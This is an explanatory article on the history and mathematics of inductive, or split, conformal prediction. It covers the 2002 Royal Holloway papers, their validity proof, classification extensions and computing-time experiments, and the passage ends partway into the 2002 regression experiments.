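# The 2002 inductive confidence machine papers and the origin of split conformal prediction

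## Prediction with confidence before 2002, and why it was slow

Split conformal prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction, turns the output of an ordinary learning algorithm into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. For a user who accepts a 5 per cent error rate, the set might be a range of house prices or a short list of diagnoses, and the probability that it misses the true answer is at most 5 per cent. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Volodya Vovk and Alex Gammerman, all of Royal Holloway, University of London, introduced the method in 2002 as the inductive confidence machine (ICM). It holds back part of the training data to measure the errors of a model trained on the rest. Researchers in their department had already developed a method with the same guarantee, the transductive confidence machine (TCM), but it retrained the model for every possible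 answer to every new case, which made it too slow for all but small data sets.

### Bare predictions

Most learning algorithms return only an answer. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues called this a bare prediction in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002). Their example was the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest gap it can find and outputs one number for each new case. The user had to rely on past experience or loose theoretical bounds to judge how far to trust that number.

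Bayesian methods measure how far a prediction can be trusted by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible models, and using the data to work out how probable each label is. Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001), in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. In the Bayesian reading, the size of the penalty, a, encodes a belief about how large the true weights are. They generated artificial data for which a = 1 was exactly right, and with that value the Bayesian intervals contained the stated share of labels. With a = 10,000, the 90 per cent intervals contained only about 15 per cent of the labels. Their width had hardly changed, so a user could not have detected the problem from the output.

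That is an extreme mistake, equivalent to assuming the weights are a hundred times smaller than they are. The group's results on real data are probably better evidence, because for those tests they had chosen *a* to give a reasonable squared error. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow on a data set of car fuel consumption and needlessly wide on one of Boston house prices.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory avoids priors. It assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and it bounds the probability that a trained rule will err. In *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002) calculated one of its tightest bounds for the US Postal Service digits, a handwriting benchmark used throughout this work, with 7,291 training images. For a support vector machine trained on l examples, d of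 which are support vectors (the examples that fix the boundary), the bound is roughly d·ln(el/d)/(l − d). With d = 274, this gives 0.17 for a classifier that separates one digit from the rest. Ten digits need ten classifiers, so the bound on the total error is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The comparison is a little unfair to PAC theory, which aims for a stronger guarantee. For nearly every training set, a PAC bound limits the error rate of the particular rule learned from it. The Royal Holloway group's guarantee covers only the error rate averaged over training sets and new examples together. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes this as the difference between results with two parameters and results with one.

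Statisticians had pursued the weaker aim for decades under the name of tolerance regions. In the simplest case, the largest of nineteen measurements serves as a 95 per cent upper limit for a twentieth from the same source, because the probability that the twentieth exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20, whatever the distribution. Papadopoulos and colleagues described their own work as essentially a search for tolerance regions without parametric assumptions. In their view, the statistical tradition had never dealt with the high-dimensional problems of machine learning, such as digit images of 256 pixels each.

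### Exchangeability, scores and p-values

The rule about the nineteen measurements relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some finite sequences whose terms are dependent. For example, when the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are shuffled, every order is equally likely, but the draws are dependent because no number can appear twice. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) presented their theory for independent draws in *Learning by Transduction* and remarked near the end that they had used only exchangeability.

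Assuming independent draws, rather than only exchangeability, would have gained them little. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recounts a later theorem by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that, when the number of classes is small, no method valid for independent draws can do much better than one that relies on exchangeability alone. Both assumptions are still demanding, because data from a drifting source will generally violate them. Vovk recalls that Leibniz objected to Jacob Bernoulli that causes do not stay constant.

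Unlike measurements, labelled examples have no natural order, so the group reduced each example to a number. This number, its nonconformity score, is large when the example fits badly with the others. Proedrou and colleagues calculated the score from distances. In the simplest version, it is the distance to the nearest example with the same label divided by the distance to the nearest example with a different label.

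Suppose a botanist has nine leaves. Five are from species A and measure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm, and four are from species B and measure 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm. A tenth leaf measures 3.5 cm. Each leaf's score is its distance in length from the nearest leaf with the same label, divided by its distance from the nearest leaf with the other label. The p-value of a label is the share of all ten scores that are at least as large as the new leaf's, including its own. If the new leaf is labelled A, its score is 0.5/7.5, or about 0.07. Eight of the other nine leaves score higher, so the p-value of A is 9/10. If the new leaf is labelled B, its score is 7.5/0.5, or 15, which is far above every other leaf's, so the p-value of B is 1/10.

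The predictive region consists of the labels whose p-value exceeds the significance level δ, the error rate the user accepts. At δ = 10 per cent the botanist can rule out B. At 5 per cent both labels remain in the region, however odd B looks, because a p-value calculated from ten scores cannot be below 1/10. The whole calculation has to be repeated for each label because the old leaves' scores also depend on the label guessed for the new leaf. The 3 cm leaf, for example, scores 0.06 when its new neighbour is labelled A and 2 when it is labelled B.

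### The transductive confidence machine

With a general underlying algorithm in place of the distances, the TCM works as follows.

1. Add the new example to the training set with one candidate label.
2. Train the underlying algorithm on the enlarged set.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for every example in that set, old and new.
4. Compute the p-value of the candidate label from the rank of the new example's score.
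5. Repeat the first four steps for every other label, and keep the labels whose p-value exceeds δ.
6. Go back to the original training set and begin again with the next new example.

Step 2 takes the most computation, but it is needed because an algorithm usually fits the examples it has trained on better than others. If the old examples took part in training and the new one did not, the new one would tend to look strange even with its true label, and its rank would mean nothing. Gammerman and Vovk's exact requirement is that swapping two examples must swap their scores and leave all the other scores unchanged. Under exchangeability, the new example with its true label is then equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value is therefore δ or less with probability at most δ, so the region misses the true label with probability at most δ.

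This property is called validity, and it holds for any score that meets the requirement, even a poorly chosen one. A region that always contains every label is also valid. A better TCM is more efficient, meaning that its regions are smaller. Efficiency depends on how well the underlying algorithm and the score suit the data. In the ridge regression experiment with a = 10,000, the TCM's intervals still covered the stated share of labels but became much wider. Gammerman and Vovk concluded that such a method can at worst give a useless prediction, while a Bayesian method can give a misleading one.

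They give a medical case in which the size of the region is informative. For one patient with acute abdominal pain, the two highest p-values among nine possible diagnoses were 80.56 per cent for dyspepsia and 5.72 per cent for cholecystitis (an inflamed gall bladder), and the lowest was 0.16 per cent. The 90 per cent region contained only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. The 95 per cent region also included cholecystitis, and the 99 per cent region contained five diagnoses, including appendicitis.

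### From support vectors to ranks, 1996–1999

The idea took shape in the summer of 1996, in discussions between Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, who was then writing a book that covered support vector machines. Vovk had been a student of Andrei Kolmogorov and worked on what it means for a finite sequence to look random. By his own account, he had not taken the assumption of independent draws very seriously until he met Vapnik, who often made it without stating it.

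Their 1998 paper used a crude score, giving 1 to a support vector and 0 to any other example. They considered two "pictures" of the data, one with the new point in the positive class and one with it in the negative class, and proved that the point must be a support vector in at least one of them. A label can be rejected safely if only a small share of the examples in its picture are support vectors, and the confidence is one minus that share. On the task of telling 2s from 7s, with 800 training digits and 100 test digits, the confidences were around 90 per cent, but the method made five errors, compared with one for an ordinary support vector machine. When the new point was a support vector in both pictures, the method chose the picture with more support vectors, which was typically the wrong one. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's prediction and attached the new confidence to it.

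A finer score removed much of the trouble. Training a support vector machine assigns each example a weight, its Lagrange multiplier, which is zero for examples that do not affect the trained machine and large for outliers. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, ranked these weights, which gave the p-value its present form. They predicted the label with the largest p-value and took one minus the second largest as the confidence. They also reported the largest p-value as "credibility", which is low when an example looks strange under every label. In a test on recognising the digit 8, three of 100 predictions were wrong, and all three had confidence of at least 95 per cent but credibility of at most 5 per cent. With 200 training examples, the method was about as accurate as an ordinary support vector machine, making 186 errors against 191 over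 20,000 runs. With only 20 examples it did worse, making 640 errors against 522.

Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders gave the general scheme in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (1999). Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf had shown that there is a universal test that would eventually detect every kind of non-randomness in a data sequence. An ideal predictor would complete the data with each candidate label in turn and reject the labels that make the sequence look non-random. No computer can run the universal test, so Vovk and his colleagues approximated it with rank-based p-values. On the 2s and 7s, average confidence for the typical digits rose from 0.90 with the yes-or-no score to 0.998 with ranks. Vovk now dates conformal prediction proper to this paper.

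### Two ways to save computing time

None of this helped with step 2. The group estimated that the 1999 method would have needed about a month to classify the 2,007 test digits of the postal benchmark.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, in *Computationally Efficient Transductive Machines* (2000), reduced the computation with a hash function, a simple formula that assigns each image to one of a few groups in a way that looks random. Before any new example arrived, they trained one support vector machine for each pair of class and group, leaving out the examples of that class in that group. To test a label for a new digit, they found the digit's group, picked the machine for that group and label, and compared the new digit's distance from the boundary with the distances of the left-out examples. The machine had been trained on neither the new digit nor the left-out examples, so the comparison was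 fair, and no retraining was necessary. On the 2s and 7s, the computing time fell from more than five hours to about a minute.

Hashing made the p-values coarser. The older method ranked a new digit among roughly 1,300 others, while the hashed version with three groups ranked it among about 225. This raised the smallest attainable p-value from below 0.1 per cent to over 0.4 per cent. On all ten digits the error rate was between 5.4 and 6 per cent, against 4.3 per cent for an ordinary support vector machine with the same settings. The procedure also required training more machines, thirty for ten digits and three groups, and it sorted the examples by class, which has no direct counterpart when labels are real numbers. The authors expected an extension to regression to be easy but did not give one.

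Regression is harder for the TCM because a label such as a price or a temperature can take infinitely many values, and retraining for each is impossible. Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk (2001), in *Ridge Regression Confidence Machine*, showed how to compute the exact predictive region for ridge regression without retraining for each label. The fitted values in ridge regression are a matrix times the list of labels, and the matrix depends only on the attributes. The prediction error of each example i is therefore aᵢ + bᵢy, where y is the candidate label of the new example and the constants aᵢ and bᵢ are calculated only once. The score is the absolute value of this error. As y varies, an old example's score can move above or below the new example's score only where the two are equal, which in general happens at no more than two values of y. These values, taken over all the old examples, divide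 the line into finitely many pieces on which the p-value is constant, and the predictive region is the union of the pieces where the p-value exceeds δ.

The shortcut depends entirely on that straight-line relationship. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, names nearest-neighbour regression as another case with a shortcut, and *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) calls the exact computation infeasible in general, except in a few cases. Trying a grid of candidate values does not really solve the problem. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) points out that a valid label may lie between two grid points, which affects coverage, and that retraining a deep neural network for every candidate is infeasible. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) still gives repeated refitting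 as the reason the full method requires so much computation.

Even with the ridge regression shortcut, the constants had to be recomputed for every new example, because its attributes enter the matrix. Vapnik had originally promoted transduction, which reasons directly from known cases to a new one without first forming a general rule, partly in the hope of finding faster algorithms. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that transduction had instead made predictions with confidence slower to compute, and it was not clear how to make such predictions without it.

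## The 2002 regression paper and its proof

The inductive confidence machine keeps the new example out of training, and keeps some of the old examples out as well, so that the comparison between old and new is fair. Papadopoulos and colleagues presented it in January 2002 at a symposium on artificial intelligence and mathematics in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and published it in the proceedings of the European Conference on Machine Learning, held in Helsinki that August. They applied it to regression, with ridge regression as the underlying algorithm.

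The hashing method of 2000 and the ICM both leave examples out of training, but the ICM needs only one trained rule and one set of left-out examples for all candidate labels and new examples.

### Splitting the training set

The procedure of Papadopoulos and colleagues uses l training examples, each with attributes x and a label y, to produce a predictive region for the label of a new example.

1. Split the l examples into a proper training set of m examples and a calibration set of the other k = l − m.
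2. Fit ridge regression to the proper training set. This gives a rule that turns any attributes x into a prediction ŷ.
3. Apply the rule to each calibration example and record the absolute residual |y − ŷ|, the distance between the label and the prediction. These k distances are the nonconformity scores, which the paper calls strangeness measures.
4. Apply the rule to the new example. A candidate label y for it has the score |y − ŷ|.
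5. Count how many of the k + 1 scores, the candidate's own included, are at least as large as the candidate's. Divide by k + 1 to get the p-value p(y).
6. Keep every y for which p(y) exceeds the significance level δ.

The first three steps happen only once, however many new examples follow.

The residuals of the proper training set are unsuitable for step 3 because they tend to be too small. A very flexible rule might fit all of its training examples exactly. Its residuals on them would then be zero, so its intervals would have zero width and miss almost every new label. The calibration residuals do not have this bias, because neither the calibration examples nor the new example was used to fit the rule.

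### The explicit interval

A short calculation makes it unnecessary to check infinitely many labels in Step 6. Let r be the distance between a candidate label and the prediction, and let N be the number of calibration residuals at least as large as r. The p-value also counts the candidate's own score, so it equals (N + 1)/(k + 1), and the label stays in the region when N + 1 > δ(k + 1).

Suppose δ(k + 1) is a whole number j. The condition then becomes N ≥ j, so at least j calibration residuals must be r or larger. This is true exactly when r is no larger than the j-th largest calibration residual, so the predictive region is the prediction plus or minus that residual.

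Take nine calibration houses, with prices in thousands of dollars and these residuals:

0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 4.5

The rule predicts 22.0 for a new house, and the user accepts an error rate of 20 per cent. Here k + 1 = 10, so j = 2. The second largest residual is 3.1, so the interval runs from 18.9 to 25.1.

A price of 25.0 lies just inside the region. Its score is 3.0, and three of the ten scores are at least that large (3.1, 4.5 and its own), so its p-value is 3/10. A price of 25.2 lies just outside because its score is 3.2 and only two scores are at least that large (4.5 and its own), so its p-value is 2/10, which does not exceed 20 per cent. Papadopoulos and colleagues printed the interval without its endpoints, but the endpoints belong to the region, since a price of exactly 25.1 also has a p-value of 3/10.

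At δ = 10 per cent the largest residual sets the width, and the interval runs from 17.5 to 26.5. Below 10 per cent the region is the whole number line and includes even a price of a million dollars, because a p-value calculated from ten scores cannot be below 1/10, as with the ten leaves.

A bounded interval therefore requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration examples, which is 9 for an error rate of 10 per cent, 19 for 5 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent. The figure of 19 matches the old rule about nineteen measurements. The ICM handles examples with many attributes by applying that rule to the errors of a trained model.

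When δ(k + 1) is not a whole number, it is rounded down to give j, and the error rate is slightly lower than the user requested. With 100 calibration examples and δ = 5 per cent, j is 5 and the rate is 5/101, or 4.95 per cent. A calibration set of 99 avoids the rounding at all the usual levels, because k + 1 = 100. The largest residual gives the 99 per cent interval, the fifth largest the 95 per cent interval and the tenth largest the 90 per cent interval. Papadopoulos and colleagues held back 99 examples in their tests on Boston house prices. With 98, they would have had no bounded interval at the 99 per cent level.

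They also considered the reverse problem, in which the user chooses an interval and asks how much confidence to place in it. For the nine houses and the interval from 18 to 26, every price outside has a p-value of at most 2/10, so the confidence is 80 per cent. The formula printed in the paper gives 90 per cent, although the 90 per cent region is wider than this interval. This appears to be a slip, and it does not affect the main method. The formula uses only the endpoint farther from the prediction, so it would also give 90 per cent for the interval from 22 to 26, which leaves out every price below the prediction.

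### Proposition 1

The paper's central result, Proposition 1, is that the ICM is valid, meaning that the true label of the new example falls outside the region with probability at most δ. A label falls outside the region when its p-value is δ or less. The result holds for every δ and every probability distribution, provided that all l + 1 examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

The proof begins by fixing the proper training set. This also fixes the trained rule, so each score depends only on its own example. Only the k calibration examples and the new one remain random, k + 1 draws in all.

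We can think of these draws as happening in two stages. The first produces the k + 1 examples as an unordered set, and the second puts them in random order. The first k examples become the calibration set, and the last becomes the new example. Because the draws are independent and come from one distribution, all (k + 1)! orderings are equally probable.

After the first stage, all k + 1 scores are known, but not which of them belongs to the new example. Let j be δ(k + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The new example's p-value is δ or less exactly when at most j of the scores, including its own, are at least as large as its own.

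At most j of the k + 1 examples can have this property, even when some scores are equal. By definition, at most j examples score at least as high as the lowest-scoring example with the property, and these include every example that has it. The shuffle therefore puts such an example in last place with probability at most j/(k + 1), which is at most δ.

This bound holds for every unordered set the first stage can produce, so it also holds on average over those sets. This is true for every proper training set, so averaging over the training sets completes the proof.

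With the nine houses, the 20 per cent interval misses only if the new house is one of the two worst-fitting houses out of ten. Under the shuffle, this has probability 2/10 when no two scores are equal. No step of the proof requires a large sample, so the guarantee holds with nine calibration examples just as it does with nine thousand.

Papadopoulos and colleagues remarked that they had proved a stronger result than the proposition, since the bound holds for each fixed proper training set. The proper training set need not come from the same source as the other examples. A rule fitted to house prices in another city would still give valid intervals, as long as the calibration houses and the new house were exchangeable.

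### Which scores are allowed

Absolute residuals are one possible score. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the proof to identify the condition that any score must meet. An example's score may depend on that example, the proper training set, and the unordered set containing the calibration examples and the new example, but not on which member of that set is the new one.

An analyst can easily break this condition by accident, for example by trying several ridge penalties and keeping the one that makes the calibration residuals smallest. Because the penalty was chosen to suit the calibration examples and not the new one, the new example's score will tend to be too high relative to theirs, and the interval too narrow. The analyst could safely choose the penalty using the proper training set alone.

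The condition does not require the rule to be accurate. Suppose a software fault adds 10 to every prediction for the nine houses and the new one. Most of the calibration residuals rise to about 10, and the interval widens to match. It is centred in the wrong place and includes many prices that a sound rule would exclude, but it still misses the true price with probability at most δ. This is because the proof compares the rule's error on the new example with its errors on the calibration examples, and the fault affects them all alike. A poor model therefore reduces efficiency but not validity, as with the TCM.

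### Intervals of varying width

With absolute residuals as scores, every new example gets an interval of the same width, which is 6.2 for the nine houses. If some labels are much harder to predict than others, this width can be larger than necessary for the easy ones and too small for the hard ones. For example, a 90 per cent interval might miss 2 per cent of ordinary houses and 18 per cent of unusual ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the average miss rate would still be the promised 10 per cent.

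Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore proposed a second score, which divides the residual by a predicted error size σ:

score = |y − ŷ| / σ, where σ = e^μ

Here μ is a ridge regression prediction of the logarithm of the absolute residual, ln|y − ŷ|, from the attributes x. The condition on scores requires fitting this second regression on the proper training set, not the calibration set.

The logarithm ensures that σ is always positive, whereas a direct ridge prediction of the error size could be negative. Papadopoulos and colleagues noted that the logarithm also gives relatively more weight to examples close to the rule's predictions. On a logarithmic scale, an increase in error from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 1 to 10. The logarithm has drawbacks too, because a very small residual may be due to chance, and a residual of exactly zero has no logarithm.

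As before, a label stays in the region if its score is no larger than the j-th largest calibration score, so the interval is the prediction plus or minus σ times that calibration score. Suppose the j-th largest score is 1.5 and the rule predicts 22.0 for each of two houses. An ordinary house with σ = 1.2 gets the interval 22.0 ± 1.8, and an unusual one with σ = 3.0 gets 22.0 ± 4.5.

Only the relative sizes of the σ values affect the intervals. The second regression learns from residuals on the proper training set, which tend to be too small, so it will probably underestimate errors on new examples. But if it halved every σ, every calibration score would double and the intervals would stay the same. Bad relative estimates make the intervals less efficient but not invalid, because the score still meets the condition. Even good estimates do not extend the guarantee to ordinary and unusual houses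 separately, since Proposition 1 covers only the average over both.

### Vovk's on-line version

Proposition 1 concerns a single new example, and its error rate is an average over many training sets, each used for one prediction. Gammerman and Vovk called this scheme artificial and thought it was an exaggeration to say that it controls the number of errors. A user typically has one training set and many new examples to predict.

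Over such a run, each ICM region still misses with probability at most δ, but Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) noted in *Classification with Reject Option* that the errors are not independent. All the regions depend on the same calibration scores. If the nine calibration houses were unusually easy to predict, a half-width of 3.1 would be too small for the houses that followed, and more than 20 per cent of the intervals could miss.

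In *On-line Confidence Machines are well-calibrated*, a working paper dated April 2002, Vovk (2002) obtained a stronger guarantee by changing the setting to on-line prediction, where examples arrive one at a time and the true label of each becomes known before the next prediction. According to Vovk's project page, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, the paper introduces on-line versions of both the TCM and the ICM and proves that they are automatically calibrated, meaning that in the long run they make errors with frequency at most δ.

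A simple version, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call semi-online, keeps the trained rule and adds each new score to the calibration scores. If the new house in the example sells for 27.0, its residual of 5.0 becomes the tenth. Because 20 per cent of 11, rounded down, is still 2, the half-width of the next interval is still the second largest residual, which has risen from 3.1 to 4.5. If the house sells for 24.0 instead, its residual is 2.0 and the half-width stays at 3.1.

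The errors become independent because each p-value depends only on how the latest score ranks among all the scores so far. For example, when people arrive in random order, whether the tenth is the tallest yet does not depend on whether the ninth was the tallest of the first nine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a general proof for exchangeable data. The proof requires that no two scores are equal and that the score function does not depend on the order of the examples. The residual from a fixed rule meets the second condition.

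The error probability can still fall short of δ because of rounding and equal scores. The smoothed p-value corrects this with a random number η between 0 and 1. It counts the scores larger than the candidate's in full, but multiplies the number of scores equal to it, including its own, by η. In the house example, a price far from the prediction then has a p-value of η/10 instead of 1/10. At δ = 5 per cent, this exceeds δ half the time. The region is therefore the whole number line in half the cases and 17.5 to 26.5 in the other half, and the error probability is half of 10 per cent, which is exactly the 5 per cent requested. Few users would want an interval that depends on a random number, so smoothing is mainly of theoretical interest.

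With smoothing, each on-line prediction is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. Over 10,000 predictions at δ = 5 per cent, the expected number of errors is 500, and with a probability of about 95 per cent the actual number lies between 457 and 543. Proposition 1 alone does not allow such a calculation. Without smoothing, there are no more errors than with smoothing.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the true labels. Gammerman and Vovk gave the example of a mail sorting centre, where a program that reads postcodes would be pointless if a person also had to read every envelope. They cited a theorem by Nouretdinov and Vovk that relaxes the requirement for the smoothed TCM. The frequency of errors still converges to δ, in a somewhat weaker sense, if labels arrive often enough that the ratio of each labelled step's number to the previous one's approaches 1. A label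 for every tenth envelope is enough, but labels only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are too few, because the ratio stays at 2.

For an ICM that receives no labels after calibration, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues quote a bound that weakens as predictions accumulate. With k calibration examples, the user has to lower the significance level by i/k at the i-th new example to keep the errors within those of independent coin tosses. If k is 1,000, the errors in ten predictions at a level of 4 per cent stay within those of independent tosses with a 5 per cent chance of error. By the fiftieth prediction the correction reaches the full 5 per cent, and the bound is no longer useful.

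## Classification, computing time and the first experiments, 2002–2008

The group also extended the inductive confidence machine (ICM) from numerical labels to classes. *Qualified predictions for large data sets in the case of pattern recognition* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2002) presented an ICM for classification with nearest neighbours as the underlying algorithm. It appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning and Applications. In the same year, Surkov, Gammerman and Vovk (2002) published a separate workshop paper, *Inductive Confidence Machine for pattern recognition*.

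Papadopoulos wrote his doctoral thesis on the ICM and received the degree from Royal Holloway in 2004. According to *Abstracts of Recent PhDs* (2009), he built nearest-neighbour and neural-network versions for classification, and ridge regression and nearest-neighbour versions for regression. His *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2008) sets out the classification algorithm in full, with formulas for its computing time and tests on neural networks.

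### A p-value for each class

In classification, the ICM can calculate a p-value for each class in turn, so it needs no formula for an interval. It scores each calibration example with its true class and the new example with every possible class. It then calculates the p-values as in regression, including the new example's own score in the count.

Papadopoulos used neural networks with one output per class, scaled so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. His main score for a class is the highest output among the other classes minus that class's own output. The score is close to −1 when the network strongly favours that class and close to 1 when it strongly favours another.

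Suppose a network sorts satellite images into red, grey and damp soil, and the calibration set contains 19 images. The network's outputs for a new image lead to these p-values:

| Class | Output | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | −0.45 | 7 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Grey | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% |
| Damp | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |

A calibration image has a positive score only if the network misclassifies it. Grey gets a low p-value because the network made a mistake that bad on only one of the 19 calibration images. At a significance level of 5 per cent the predictive region contains red and grey, and at 10 per cent it contains only red.

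Papadopoulos also tried a score that divides the highest output among the other classes by the sum of the output for the class in question and a constant γ. A larger γ makes the score depend less on the class's own output. The two scores gave very similar results in his tests.

### Confidence and credibility

A user who wants a single answer can take the class with the largest p-value and report the two numbers from the 1999 TCM: confidence (one minus the second-largest p-value) and credibility (the largest p-value). In the example, the prediction is red, with 90 per cent confidence and 40 per cent credibility.

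Confidence and credibility summarise the predictive regions. Confidence is the highest confidence level at which the region contains no more than one class. Credibility is the significance level at which the region becomes empty.

Gammerman and Vovk illustrated confidence and credibility with digits from the postal benchmark, using a TCM based on support vector machines. For one handwritten 6, the p-value for 6 was 100 per cent and the next largest was 0.11 per cent, so the machine predicted 6 with a confidence of 99.89 per cent. It misread another 6 as a 4. The largest p-values were 1.43 per cent for 4 and 1.07 per cent for 2, which gave a confidence of 98.93 per cent but a credibility of only 1.43 per cent. The confidence was high because the other digits fitted the image poorly, but 4 fitted it poorly too. Gammerman and Vovk recommended trusting a prediction when its confidence is close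 to 100 per cent and its credibility is not low, for example at least 5 per cent.

Credibility can also reveal a change in the data. It is never lower than the p-value of the true class, so under exchangeability it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being 5 per cent or less. If a fifth of new cases have such low credibility, the new cases probably differ from the training examples.

A prediction's confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, which is not the probability that the prediction is correct. Papadopoulos called the argument behind it informal, because the guarantee applies to a significance level chosen in advance and the second-largest p-value depends on the data. The guarantee does imply that a prediction has at most a 1 per cent probability of being both wrong and assigned a confidence of 99 per cent or more. The error rate among the confident predictions can be higher.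 If only 2 per cent of predictions reached 99 per cent confidence, half of those could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Gammerman and Vovk noted that in regression the confidence of a single prediction is typically zero, because a slightly different value, such as a price one cent away from the best one, fits almost equally well. In classification with an ICM, the size of the calibration set limits the confidence. With 199 calibration examples, confidence cannot exceed 99.5 per cent.

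### Computing time

Papadopoulos compared the methods by counting how often each one trains the underlying algorithm. Let T(n) be the time to train it on n examples and A the time to apply the trained rule to one example. With l training examples, r test examples and c classes, the computing times are roughly:

- underlying algorithm alone: T(l) + rA
- TCM: rc × [T(l + 1) + (l + 1)A]
- ICM: T(l − k) + (k + r)A

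The TCM trains once for every combination of test example and class, and after each training it applies the new rule to all l + 1 examples to get their scores. The ICM trains only once and saves some time by training on fewer examples. Its only extra work is to apply the rule to the k calibration examples. The formulas leave out the time for calculating scores and p-values, which is usually short by comparison.

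Papadopoulos tested the neural-network ICM on three public data sets. Satellite has 4,435 training images and 2,000 test images showing six soil conditions. Shuttle has 43,500 training and 14,500 test examples, each describing conditions in a space shuttle that call for one of seven actions. Segment has 2,310 outdoor images in seven classes such as sky, grass and brick. He used tenfold cross-validation for Segment, repeating the experiment ten times with a different tenth of the images as the test set each time.

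On the Satellite data, the ordinary network took 1,321 seconds. A TCM would have to repeat the training for each of six classes for each of 2,000 images, which would take 2,000 × 6 × 1,321 seconds, or about 183 days. The ICM took 1,077 seconds.

| Data set | Calibration examples | Ordinary network, measured | ICM, measured | TCM, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 199 | 1,321 s | 1,077 s | 183 days |
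| Shuttle | 999 | 16,569 s | 11,418 s | 53 years |
| Segment | 199 | 4,982 s | 5,322 s | 93 days |

Papadopoulos did not run the TCM, because it would have taken too long. His estimates of its running time are still credible, since they require only multiplication and even leave out the time needed to apply each retrained network to the training set.

The ICM's speed advantage over the ordinary network is less certain. Papadopoulos attributed it to the smaller training set, but the ICM held back only 4.5 per cent of the Satellite examples and 2.3 per cent of the Shuttle examples from training. Computing time fell by 18 per cent on Satellite and 31 per cent on Shuttle. Variation between training runs probably accounts for most of the difference. On Segment, the ICM's network needed more passes through the data and took longer than the ordinary one.

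A TCM can avoid some of this repetition when the underlying algorithm is easy to update. The nearest-neighbour TCM of Proedrou and colleagues stored the distances between training examples. For each new example, it recalculated a training example's score only if the new example was closer to it than one of the neighbours already used.

Even with such shortcuts, the TCM has been much slower than the ICM in measured times. In *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014) timed both methods on regression problems, where the TCM used the same straight-line trick as the ridge regression version. On 506 examples the TCM took 20 seconds and the ICM 0.6 seconds. On 4,177 examples the times were about 51 minutes and 8 seconds. On sets of 8,192 examples they were over two and a half hours and about 17 seconds, so the ratio of TCM to ICM time grew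 from about 30 to more than 500.

Computing time is still a problem because models have grown as computers have become faster. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) reports times for a method that combines several models into one prediction. Full conformal prediction, as the TCM is now called, took about 25 hours per 100 test cases, while the split version took less than five minutes for all 502.

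### Accuracy after holding back examples

The ICM saves this time by training on only part of the data, which *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) still lists as a possible drawback. In Papadopoulos's tests, this reduced the network's accuracy very little. On Satellite, the ICM misclassified 10.40 per cent of the test images, against 10.24 per cent for the ordinary network, a difference of about three images in 2,000. On Segment, the error rates were 3.46 and 3.20 per cent, or 80 errors against 74. On Shuttle, both methods made six errors in 14,500, a rate of 0.0414 per cent.

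Differences of a few errors could also come from the networks' random starting weights. Papadopoulos used the ordinary network's error rate in place of the TCM's. This assumes that the two rates are similar, which is reasonable because both methods train on nearly all the same examples. The comparison covers only the single best class and does not show how much smaller the TCM's predictive regions would have been.

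The ICM's own regions were fairly informative. On Satellite, with the difference between outputs as the score, the results were:

| Confidence level | Errors | Empty | One class | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% | 0% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 95% | 4.7% | 0% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 96.2% | 3.0% |

The error rates are close to the levels requested. At 99 per cent confidence, about two images in five needed more than one class, because the network's top prediction alone is wrong a tenth of the time.

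Empty regions appear when the user accepts more errors than the network makes. On Segment, 98 per cent of the regions contained exactly one class at the 95 per cent confidence level. At the 90 per cent level, 95 per cent did, and the other 5 per cent were empty. The network was wrong on only 3.5 per cent of the images, so to bring the error rate closer to 10 per cent, the ICM had to reject even the best class for the images that fitted worst. An empty region always counts as an error, but it is also a sign that the case is unusual. The user can still get a prediction for it by choosing a higher confidence level.

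### The 2002 regression experiments

In their 2002 regression paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues had already tested whether the ICM's intervals were valid and how wide they were. They used the Boston housing data, which give 13 attributes and the typical house price, from $5,000 to $50,000, for each of 506 areas. They split the data 100 times into 382 proper training examples, 99 calibration examples and 25 test examples.

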